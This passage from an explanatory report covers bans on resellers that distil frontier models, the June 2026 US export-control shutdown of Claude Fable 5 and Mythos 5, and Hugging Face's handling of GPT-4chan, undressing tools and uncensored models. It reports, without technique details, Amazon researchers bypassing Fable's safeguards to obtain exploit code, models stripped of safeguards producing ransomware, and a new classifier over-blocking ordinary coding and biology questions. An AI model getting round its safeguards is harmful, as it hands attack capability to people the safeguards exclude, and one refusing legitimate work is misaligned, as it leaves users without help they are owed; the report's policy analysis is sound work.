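- The president would use emergency powers to impose full financial sanctions on resellers involved in known campaigns, and at the same time forbid American companies from providing AI services to designated Chinese AI developers. Developers that continued would then face full sanctions too.

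The Entity List has a gap for API access. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model", Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. Adding a reseller to the list might therefore damage the reseller's reputation without making it illegal to answer its requests. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, has proposed a Remote Access Security Act that would extend export controls to some use through the cloud, but in June the bill was still in committee.

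Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that such measures would achieve much, because the trade is profitable and its members adapt quickly. Uren thinks action against named companies is more promising. Alibaba, for instance, has something to lose because its shares are listed in New York and it does business in the United States. But the government would have to accept a dispute with Beijing. Reuters reported in June that the administration had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid raising tensions.

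Uren is probably right about small resellers, which can close and reopen under other names. The case for acting against the largest ones is stronger, because they need a reputation, regular customers and a steady supply of accounts, which they cannot rebuild quickly. But prosecutions take months or years, so they cannot help a provider that has to stop a dangerous use this week.

### Customers banned by mistake

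Anthropic's February disclosure gives no figure for honest customers whose accounts the company closed by mistake. Such mistakes are a real risk because individual requests in these campaigns often looked ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which thousands of real analysts might send. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

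Even a small error rate can affect many people. A provider might have 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent. A detection system that caught every fraudulent account and flagged just one in a thousand honest ones would still flag nearly 10,000 honest accounts, or about three in ten of all the accounts it flagged. If the provider banned them all automatically, the resellers would start replacing their accounts within hours, while a small business might have its product offline for days as it tried to get someone at the provider to hear its appeal.

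Banning an intermediary can cut off many honest customers at once. Legitimate services such as OpenRouter let software developers use several companies' models through one connection, and may send requests to the provider under OpenRouter's own credentials. CNAS points out that a request from a Chinese lab then looks like any other OpenRouter request. The provider should ask OpenRouter to identify and remove the lab before it considers banning the whole service.

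Country and ownership bans exclude blameless people even when the provider applies them correctly. Read literally, Anthropic's rule covers Volvo Cars, a Swedish company, because the Chinese group Geely owns most of it. An engineer in Gothenburg would lose access at work no matter how anyone there had used Claude. Anthropic accepts this because it worries about what Chinese law could force the owner to do, which an individual's good behaviour does not change.

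An account ban has no such justification if the provider has picked the wrong account. When the evidence is weak and the possible harm is modest, the provider could limit how many requests the account may send while a person reviews it, and ban it only if the review confirms the suspicion. If the danger is serious and immediate, the provider should suspend the account first, but it then needs enough staff to hear appeals within hours. Otherwise the people cut off longest will be those who had no spare account and would not buy one from a reseller.

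## Withdrawing a model from every customer: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer, in response to a US government order that covered only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The case also shows that a company can quickly and completely withdraw a model whose weights it has never released.

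### The evening of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that this happened almost by accident, when Jassy mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had already passed the finding to Anthropic.

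On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). They failed, and that afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring it to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

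| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and tell it to take both models down | – |
| 5:21 pm | The letter arrives | 0 |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that it has revoked access in all regions | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 4 hours 40 minutes |

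Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter. The times of the two notices come from copies kept by the monitoring service IsDown, in *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Axios reported the other two times.

The shutdown therefore took roughly three and a half to four and a half hours from the order. The technical step was probably faster, because Anthropic first had to work out what the order required, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick after reading the letter. It is unclear when that evening Anthropic decided to comply, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that time its engineers needed.

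Several news reports mention a 90-minute limit, which officials seem to have set in the earlier phone call. An Anthropic source told Axios that the officials who called at 1 pm gave the company 90 minutes to remove the models. A source familiar with Anthropic gave Fortune (2026) the same figure. That deadline passed at 2:30 pm with both models still running. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* instead attributes the limit to the letter, in which case Anthropic would have missed the deadline by about two hours.

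Anthropic's statement mentions no deadline, and its later account describes the order as taking effect immediately. The 90-minute figure therefore comes only from unnamed people close to the company. Even if they are right, 90 minutes is how long the government was willing to wait, so it doesn't establish how fast Anthropic could act.

### Why answering a question might be an export

American export law requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, can send a company an "is informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. BIS had used these letters to stop sales of advanced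 chips to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the second power is a poor fit for an order that applied to every foreign person, including citizens of America's allies.

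An export in this sense can take place entirely within the United States. If an American manufacturer shows controlled blueprints for an engine part to an Indian engineer at its factory in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents, but it covers people on temporary work visas, including some of Anthropic's staff.

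The legal difficulty is that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology. The Indian engineer who has studied the blueprints may be able to make the part, but a Fable customer sees only the model's answers and learns nothing about its weights or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that calling those answers a release of the model is a considerable stretch. It compares them with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Export rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the original program. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export.

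The government's best reply is probably that access may gradually give away some of the technology, if a laboratory can copy a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic itself had complained about this practice, known as distillation, in February.

Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but thought it depended on what the order was meant to control. The weights fit the law best, but customers never receive them, so controlling the weights would affect only foreign employees. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build cyberattack tools. But to ban all foreign use on that basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, was more sceptical and told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

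No court ruled on the question in this case. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. The company dropped its suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented the company.

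### How an order about foreigners cut off Americans

The letter's terms did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no way to check nationality that fast. Even a plainly American company might employ foreign nationals who used the same account. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, disabling both models for everyone was the only safe way to comply that evening.

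The government may have wanted this result, even though it worded the order narrowly. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of the call between Amodei and Lutnick. According to the official, Amodei had realised that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The order also made the fault harder to repair. Rozenshtein warned that it could keep the models from some of the researchers needed to fix them. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading AI companies were born abroad. The order must have excluded a smaller share, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents. Commerce did not exempt Anthropic's foreign employees until 26 June, two weeks after the letter.

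### The dispute over Amazon's report

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Both sides agree that the prompting technique got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much that mattered.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Three of them, its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the demonstration, including the small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable's filters blocked as a precaution. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it argued that recalling models for such narrow faults would "essentially halt all new model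 deployments" across the industry.

Officials described the problem as far more serious. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, wrote that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product before safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said "our hands were tied". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. The company also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

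Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, gave the Commerce Department's fullest public explanation to a congressional committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had acted on its own assessment of how dangerous it would be for the model to spread, which he attributed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body.

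Kessler's account is hard to reconcile with the timing if the evaluation began with Amazon's report, because the letter came about a day after Jassy called Bessent. It is more believable if officials were already worried. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had also threatened such controls a few weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign telecoms company they suspected of links to China. Anthropic withdrew that company's access. The Amazon report may have prompted the order without being its only cause.

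Most outside security experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the kind of questions defenders normally ask. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she called the government's response a misreading of the research and a "regulatory overreaction". Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Many of them use these models in their work, so they had both relevant expertise and an interest in regaining access.

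Some critics of the order still saw a case for caution. Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls on AI generally fail, but they accept that a model with Mythos's abilities could give a hostile user real advantages if its safeguards failed, and that controls could be justified in that case. Rozenshtein thought the facts were too unclear to reach a conclusion. He said the order could look like an overreaction, or like part of a vindictive campaign against a company the Pentagon had already blacklisted.

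The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's technique revealed. Anthropic named the models it had tested, and Moussouris reached a similar view of the report. Officials gave no comparable detail in public. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and its results do not show what someone else might have got out of Fable with a better technique.

### Does withdrawal help when other models can do the same?

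Withdrawing one model cannot prevent a harm that people can cause just as easily with another. If a criminal wants to find a flaw in a company's payroll software and GPT-5.5 will find it, losing access to Fable delays the criminal by a few minutes. The government had no plans to withdraw the other models, and it could not have ordered the Chinese developer of Kimi K2.7 to withdraw that one. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* therefore concluded that the shutdown had not improved safety.

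The argument works only for abilities that other models share. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable is the same model behind stronger safeguards. A technique that unlocked those abilities in Fable would give the criminal something unavailable elsewhere, and withdrawing Fable would take it away. An administration official drew a similar distinction, telling Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set.

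Such a withdrawal would still gain only limited time. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier assumes that other leading models are no more than a few months behind. That time could be valuable if defenders used it to repair software, but the June order prevented this by also taking Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to find flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the open letter, told Axios that the government had set "a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

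Before withdrawing a model, then, a provider or government needs to know how much a bypass adds to what people can already do. Anthropic has since proposed a way of scoring this, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal rates a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
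- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find the technique

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. A bypass would score high on at least three criteria if it let an amateur do what only Mythos can do, using a single prompt already circulating online. The proposal is a draft by companies with a commercial interest in keeping their models available, but with it, the two sides in June would at least have had the same questions to answer.

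Anthropic warned that the government's standard would halt all releases, but whether it would depends on what that standard was. If any narrow bypass justified a recall, no model could stay on sale. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that nobody can yet build a useful model that is impossible to misuse. The government ultimately asked for less than that, letting Fable return after Anthropic had fixed its vulnerability to one known bypass technique. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 more widely in July after a restricted preview.

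### The terms of return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within days. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate and it had to make more.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic no longer had to establish the nationality of each person at these organisations, which was the problem that had forced the general shutdown.

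Restoring access to Fable required a new filter. Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic expects any information that gets through to lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers only this technique, not new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

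The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging, so an engineer fixing their own company's login page may get an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the relaunch, some users complained about tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate work. The fix probably did the most harm to the programmers and security staff who had the most reason to use the model.

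Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to work with the testers. It will notify officials of significant bypasses of its safeguards and let them test the fixes. It also promised computing power for government research and round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting bypasses. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks".

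The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry got it back soon afterwards. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?*, which records service failures, lists the suspension as Anthropic's longest incident of the past year, at 19 days. The models had been closed in one evening, but reopening them required a new safeguard, tests by two government bodies and approval from several agencies.

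### How much access the shutdown removed

The order ended almost all use of both models. Anthropic could cut off access through its chat product and API directly, but it had to ask AWS to cut off access through AWS's service. AWS announced that it had done so 36 minutes after Anthropic's first notice. Companies that built Fable into their products lost it too. The web-hosting company Netlify, which passes customers' requests on to AI providers, reported early the next morning that requests for Fable were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, a small outside monitor, listed the model as offline. It tested Fable every five minutes through Anthropic's API and the intermediary OpenRouter.

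Spare accounts and resellers, the usual ways around a ban, didn't work here because both depend on Anthropic serving at least some customers. Once it refused all requests for the two models, resellers serving users in China could only sell another model under Fable's name. Anthropic had never released the weights, so anyone who wanted to keep using the models would have had to steal them or find a server that Anthropic or a cloud company had overlooked. The published accounts of the shutdown give no sign that anyone did either.

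The shutdown could not take back answers that people had already saved. Fable had been public for three days, long enough for an organised group to collect many answers for training another model. MiniMax's earlier campaign had shown how fast such a group can move to a new model. Because answers could be collected so quickly, withdrawing Fable earlier would have removed more of the risk.

The disruption was probably also limited because the models were so new. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few companies could have come to depend on it in less than a week. Withdrawing a model that had been running hospital or payroll software for a year would cause far more damage, and a government might hesitate much longer before ordering it.

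### What customers used instead

The easiest substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, which the order did not cover. AWS told customers that they could keep using it "in full confidence". IsDown lists increased errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 pm Eastern time, just after Fable became unavailable. A rush of users switching to Opus 4.8 might explain the errors, but similar ones had occurred earlier in the week.

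Competitors tried to attract customers who no longer trusted American providers. On 13 June Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used a month later to investigate its break-in, and promoted it as available without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as free from "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. The marketing may well have been a response, but Z.ai must have been preparing the release for some time, because a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained overnight.

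Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, so it shows that customers had alternatives but not that the order drove them away. The order's longer-term effect may have been on trust. Andrew Bloster, a research manager at the software security company Black Duck, told ITPro that security leaders worldwide were now wary of depending on models that could vanish from the market. Such customers might choose an open-weight model that no government can switch off, which would leave the United States with less control than before the order.

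### The rules since June

An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the government used export controls, had taken a different approach to new models. It told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could share their most advanced models with officials up to 30 days before release. Officials complained that the way Anthropic released Fable did not honour the order, although the system did not yet exist.

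Afterwards the voluntary system looked closer to a mandatory one. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Then, in July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the executive order. He expected more rules on releases. He also confirmed that BIS had not sought formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary export licence applications, because "is informed" letters do not require it.

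OpenAI went through the new process first. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. It called this a short-term step while it worked out a repeatable process with the government. Axios reported in early July that a repeatable process still needed transparent standards and timelines.

The Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the legal question by giving BIS explicit power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power when it sent the letter. The firm suggests that BIS could instead publish a general control listing the technical abilities that concern the government. Developers could then check a new model against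 the list before release and would have warning that a withdrawal order might follow.

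## Taking a model down from a download hub

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 completely because it had never released the weights. A download hub cannot recall the copies people already have, but it can restrict what new visitors do.

### What a hub can switch off

A model's page on Hugging Face usually has the model's files, a description called a model card, and a discussion section. It may also have a box where visitors can try the model in their browser. Users can build small web applications, called Spaces, around a model. The hub can restrict most of these parts separately, and the table lists its options from mildest to most severe.

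| Switch | Who loses access | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | Nobody | Everything |
| Disable the in-browser demo | People who can't run the model themselves | The files, and demos on other sites |
| Gate the files | People who refuse to identify themselves or accept the conditions | Downloads for everyone else |
| Disable downloads | All new downloaders | The page, its discussion and existing copies |
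| Delete the page | All new downloaders, and anyone who wants to read about the model | Existing copies, and derivatives on other pages |
| Ban the uploader | The uploader, and new visitors to the uploader's pages | Copies that other users have made |

A gate's strength depends on who approves the requests. If approval is automatic, anyone with an account can get the files by clicking a button. The uploader normally runs the gate, so it does little to restrain an uploader who wants the model to spread.

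Disabling a model's downloads is often better than deleting its page. Both stop new downloads, but if the page stays up, people who follow an old link find an explanation, and researchers can still read how the uploader made the model. Deletion makes more sense when the page itself does harm, for example by displaying fake nudes of a real woman.

### GPT-4chan in June 2022

Hugging Face used several of these switches on GPT-4chan within about a week. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and popular YouTuber, made the model by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where many users express racist and antisemitic views. The training data contained 134.5 million posts from three and a half years, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022).

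Kilcher then used the model to run bots that posted on the same board as if they were people. According to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), nine of the bots wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. The bots' total eventually passed 30,000.

On 3 June 2022 Kilcher published a video about the project. According to The Gradient, an online AI magazine, along with it he released the model's files on Hugging Face, code for running the model on a server, and a website where anyone could try it. He didn't release the code for the bots. The model card warned that the model would very probably produce offensive text and strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits.

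Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face about the model before its release, when the company was still building its gating tool. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that "we probably should have asked him to delay the release".

On the day of the video, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher and director of medical imaging research at the Royal Adelaide Hospital, used Twitter to alert a Hugging Face researcher to the model. The company first decided to keep the files available and disable only the demo on the model's page. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, explained the decision in *Decision to Post*, a discussion that the user KCramer had opened on that page. Disabling the demo had little effect on access, because people could still download the files or visit Kilcher's website.

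Several participants in the discussion asked Hugging Face to block the model until the gate was ready. The company left the files open while it hurried to finish the gate. On 7 June Delangue announced that a first version was live.

Hugging Face then blocked all downloads, as Delangue confirmed to Vice. The full block probably came within three days of the gate, because Mellor wrote on 10 June that Delangue had "pulled the plug". The page stayed up with a notice that described using the model to generate hate speech, spam or harassment as misuse.

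People had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times by 6 June, according to a tweet that The Gradient reproduces. Another observer put the figure at 1,500 on 7 June, and the magazine's own count for the whole period before the block is over 1,400. These are rough counts of downloads rather than people, but they suggest that at least two-thirds of the downloads took place before Hugging Face placed any restriction on the files. Some people had also posted copies elsewhere.

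Hugging Face therefore took four days from the first public complaint to restrict the files, and spent most of that time debating the case and building a better tool. It would have done better to disable downloads on the first day and debate afterwards. It could have restored the files within minutes if it had decided to keep the model, but it could not recover the copies people made while it was deciding. A temporary block would have delayed researchers by a few days. At least one researcher lost access anyway, and wrote in *Decision to Post* that the model would no longer load even after they had clicked through the gate.

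### Three views of the release

Oakden-Rayner objected to letting anyone download a model trained on 4chan posts after its author had used it to post thousands of discriminatory comments on a forum popular with teenagers, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Oakden-Rayner did not object to building and testing such a model, but proposed sharing it the way hospitals share patient data. Researchers who want a medical dataset often have to describe their project and sign an agreement, and at least one well-known dataset also requires a course in research ethics.

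Kilcher asked critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that people could not cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He said that the bot experiment had nothing to do with the hub, which only stored the files. He told The Verge that the bot code, which he had withheld, was "engineering-wise the hard part" (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*, 2022). He also thought the model was a poor tool for harassment because it was hard to make it produce text about a chosen target.

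Delangue called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but defended keeping the files. The model card and the video included warnings about the model, and it was harder to use without the demo. He thought researchers could learn from a model trained on such material, since other language models had sometimes learned from the same parts of the web. He also mentioned that GPT-4chan had beaten GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

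That last reason was weak. The Gradient points out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the test's multiple-choice questions, which are designed to draw wrong answers from people and models that hold popular false beliefs. Fine-tuning on 4chan posts may simply have made GPT-4chan forget some of those beliefs and answer more randomly.

Kilcher was right that a skilled person could have made a similar model from GPT-J, which was free to download. But he gave the trained model to people who could not or would not have trained it themselves. It was also unreasonable to ask for proof of harm a few days after the release. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that what mattered was how foreseeable the harm was. Later that month, hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed a statement condemning the deployment.

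Oakden-Rayner had asked for registered access, which would have let approved researchers download the model. Hugging Face went further and blocked all downloads, which shut out everyone who did not already have a copy. Kilcher told The Verge that, looking back, he would mostly criticise his decision to start the project.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Gorwa and Veale study how Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai handled several disputed uploads. They consider moderating AI models one of the hardest problems online platforms have faced, because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool.

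Suppose somebody fine-tunes an image generator on photographs of one actor. The resulting file contains no photographs, but it holds enough information about the actor's face to generate new images of it. A moderator who receives a complaint about the file has to run it, instead of just looking at it as they would with a picture, and the output depends on what they ask for.

A few tries were enough to show that GPT-4chan produced offensive text. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student, gave it four harmless starting texts, mostly ordinary tweets, and three of the results were offensive. One was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Other harmful models would pass such a quick test, including those that misbehave only when a particular marker appears in the request.

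Gorwa and Veale also separate the use that a model's maker intended from the uses people have actually made of it and those they might make of it. A hub runs into trouble whichever of these it relies on:

- If it judges by intention, it has to believe the uploader or guess. Kilcher denied that he had designed GPT-4chan to produce harmful content, and an uploader with worse motives can write an innocent model card.
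- If it judges by possible use, it would have to remove almost every capable image generator and programming model, since people can misuse all of them.
- If it judges by actual use, it needs evidence that it rarely has, because a downloaded model runs on somebody else's machine.

There is more evidence about demos, because Hugging Face can run them on its own servers. In the summer of 2026, researchers used this hosting to measure what people were asking some of the demos to do.

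### The study of image tools

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) on 28 July 2026. The study describes three tests of Hugging Face's Spaces, which then numbered about 1.5 million.

They first collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June, up to 100 in each, and had an AI model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these had any check on their output, and none checked the text or pictures that users put in. The AI reviewer may have missed some safeguards, and a Space without any would still be fairly safe if the model behind it refused harmful requests.

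The second test therefore covered the models themselves, using nine behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word request to make the person topless. They did not disguise the request or try to trick the models. Seven of the nine complied.

To find out what real users wanted, the team then put up its own image-editing Spaces. These looked ordinary and had no sexual branding, but they gave every user an error message instead of an image. In one week they recorded 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. An AI model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

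About 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those, or roughly 650 in a week, asked the tool to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the user's picture. Women were the targets in 95% of them. Around 50 of the sexual requests concerned a minor. Recognisable public figures accounted for under 4% of all requests, so most of the people in the pictures were private individuals or AI-generated. The researchers could not tell how many were real.

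Bouchaud and Semenzin treat 73% as a minimum, because Spaces that advertise sexual content presumably attract even more such requests. But the figure could be too high, because every user got an error message and some probably reworded their request and tried again, so one person could be counted several times. It also covers only image editing, not all use of Hugging Face. Even if the true share were half as large, Hugging Face's ban on sexual content without consent would be failing badly on these tools.

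AI Forensics shared its findings with Hugging Face before publication and included some of the company's feedback without identifying it. The study does not show that the company then closed the Spaces. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) report in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that in August, after the study came out, they found several Spaces that could undress people.

Their note also answers an objection to the study, that Hugging Face can't moderate Spaces because each one runs whatever code its author wrote. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% use the same framework, Gradio, which lets other programs send them requests. A hub could therefore send each of these Spaces a test picture of a person and ask it to undress them. Existing software can check whether the face in the result matches the original and whether the image is sexual. If both are true, the hub has good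 grounds to disable the Space.

Bouchaud and Faddoul built a working prototype of this system. They acknowledge that it depends on an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and that it would miss images that degrade a clothed person. It would also miss Spaces that generate a celebrity from a name alone. These gaps matter less because private individuals were the targets of 96% of the requests for nonconsensual intimate images.

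Closing a Space also works better than most other steps a hub can take. When Hugging Face hosts the application, closing the Space shuts it off for everyone, much as closing an API does, unless another user has copied its code into a new Space. The people who lose access are also less likely to have the skill or hardware to run the model themselves.

Public authorities may press the company to act. The French commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, to Arcom, which regulates French media, and to Pharos, a police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, contrasts the EU's new ban on "nudify" apps with tools that don't need to be apps. That worry applies more to bare model files than to Spaces,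 which already have a user interface.

### Similar models, different treatment

Hugging Face has sometimes removed one model and left up others that did much the same thing. 404 Media reported in November 2023 that Hugging Face had removed several models that could make the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, sing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. The co-founder who removed one of the Xi models cited the terms of the underlying software and Hugging Face's own rule against impersonating people without their consent. Both reasons seem to apply equally to the Biden models.

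There is no direct evidence that Hugging Face removed the models to please Beijing, though it could look that way because a few weeks earlier the company had confirmed that China was blocking its site, which it called "regrettable". Somebody may have complained about the Xi models and not about the others. But a hub that acts only on the complaints it receives will treat similar models differently even if its staff are impartial.

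Models that make sexual images of celebrities are a clearer failure, because Hugging Face's policy leaves little doubt that they are banned. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens built specifically to make pornographic images of famous women, including teenagers. The models had explicit file names and were easy to find.

Removing such models one at a time achieves little, probably because there are so many of them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examined Hugging Face and Civitai. According to a summary in ASIS International's *Researchers*, it mainly found that people could download nearly 35,000 tools for making deepfakes of identifiable people from one platform alone, and had done so almost 15 million times since 2022. That averages about 430 downloads per tool. Removing the most popular ones first would help,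 but a hub would have to search for the rest itself instead of waiting for each victim to find and report the tools that target her.

The October 2026 removal of a GLM-5.3 derivative marketed for cyberattacks followed the same pattern. Stokel-Walker found that its uploader still had several other models on the hub, including another version of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards. The uploader claims that this version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, and users only have to accept some conditions to download it. Another uploader describes a GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and claims to have used it in tests to produce working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a victim types).

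In July the hub had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that somebody has removed their safeguards. That is only about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site, and the count doesn't show how capable they are. Many are probably too small to help much with an attack, and people also use uncensored models for things like adult fiction. Still, the tags would be an easy place for Hugging Face to start a systematic review of these models.

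### The case for leaving altered models up

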